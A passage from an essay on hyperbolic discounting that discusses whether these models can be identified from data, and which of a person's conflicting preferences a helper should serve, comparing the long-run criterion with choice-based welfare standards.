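Abbring and Daljord (2019) reject this argument in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"*. When there are more equations than unknowns, most conceivable data sets fit no values of the unknowns. The data sets that the model can produce are a vanishingly small share of the total, and Fang and Wang's claim about "almost every" data set leaves them out. Counting equations isn't enough. If we measure the sum of two numbers three times, we have three equations and two unknowns, but we still can't find either number.

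The criticism is convincing, but it shows only that the proof fails. Abbring and Daljord call the identification of partial naivety an open question, and Abbring and colleagues think Fang and Wang's model may still be identified. They also mention a proof for partly naive people in a three-period model with particular exclusion restrictions.

All these models assume that people judge probabilities correctly, so a researcher who used them could mistake a woman's optimism about her risk of cancer for a dislike of mammograms.

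### Which self should a helper serve?

Suppose the observer learns that the film is worth 4 and feeling rested is worth 6. A hyperbolic discounter plans an early night two days ahead, then prefers the film when the evening comes, so the helper still has to decide which preference to serve.

The economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin favour a long-run criterion, which sets b to 1 and leaves γ unchanged. If the person's weight of one half on tomorrow comes from a b of 0.56 and a γ of 0.9, the early night is better under this criterion (5.4 against 4). One argument for the criterion is that the person agrees with it except when one of the rewards is immediate.

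The criterion depends on separating b from γ, which economists find hard to do with real data. It also doesn't apply directly to true hyperbolic discounting, which has no separate factor to remove, so the helper would have to choose γ on other grounds.

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel object that it is arbitrary to treat one of a person's perspectives as the correct one. The plan and the later choice both belong to the same person, and nothing marks either as the mistake. As Bernheim explains, their alternative defines welfare directly by what people choose, without assuming a hidden objective behind the choices. Roughly, one option is better than another only if the person never picks the second when both are available.

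This avoids the arbitrary choice, but it gives the helper no answer in the film example, because the person picks each option at some point. The helper needs separate evidence that one of the choices was a mistake. Enke and colleagues' finding that people miscalculate repeated discounting could be such evidence for decisions about money, but it is harder to see how someone who watches a film has miscalculated. Bernheim says in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* that he no longer fully agrees with all his earlier positions, including some in the 2009 paper with Rangel.

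It is also unclear whether favouring the present is an error. Ericson and Laibson (2018) use the term "present-focused preferences" for many models that give priority to immediate experience, and note that these preferences need not be inconsistent. Someone with a constant γ of 0.5 chooses the film as often as the hyperbolic discounter does, but also prefers it two days in advance and never changes their mind. This person has no present bias for the long-run criterion to remove, so the criterion recommends the film. Two people who behave identically every evening, and who place the same values on the film and on feeling rested, could therefore need opposite advice.

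The choice of standard also determines how much the ambiguity in the rewards matters. A helper that serves the preference the person has in the evening can recommend the film without knowing which row of the table is true. Under a long-run standard with a γ of 0.9, the helper needs to know whether feeling rested is worth more than 2.5. If it serves the preference the person had two days earlier, the threshold is 4.

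The helper could offer a commitment in advance, such as an app that blocks films after ten o'clock, and let the person decide. As with the gym contract, a sophisticated person who wants the early night has a reason to accept, but a naive person who wants it just as much may refuse.
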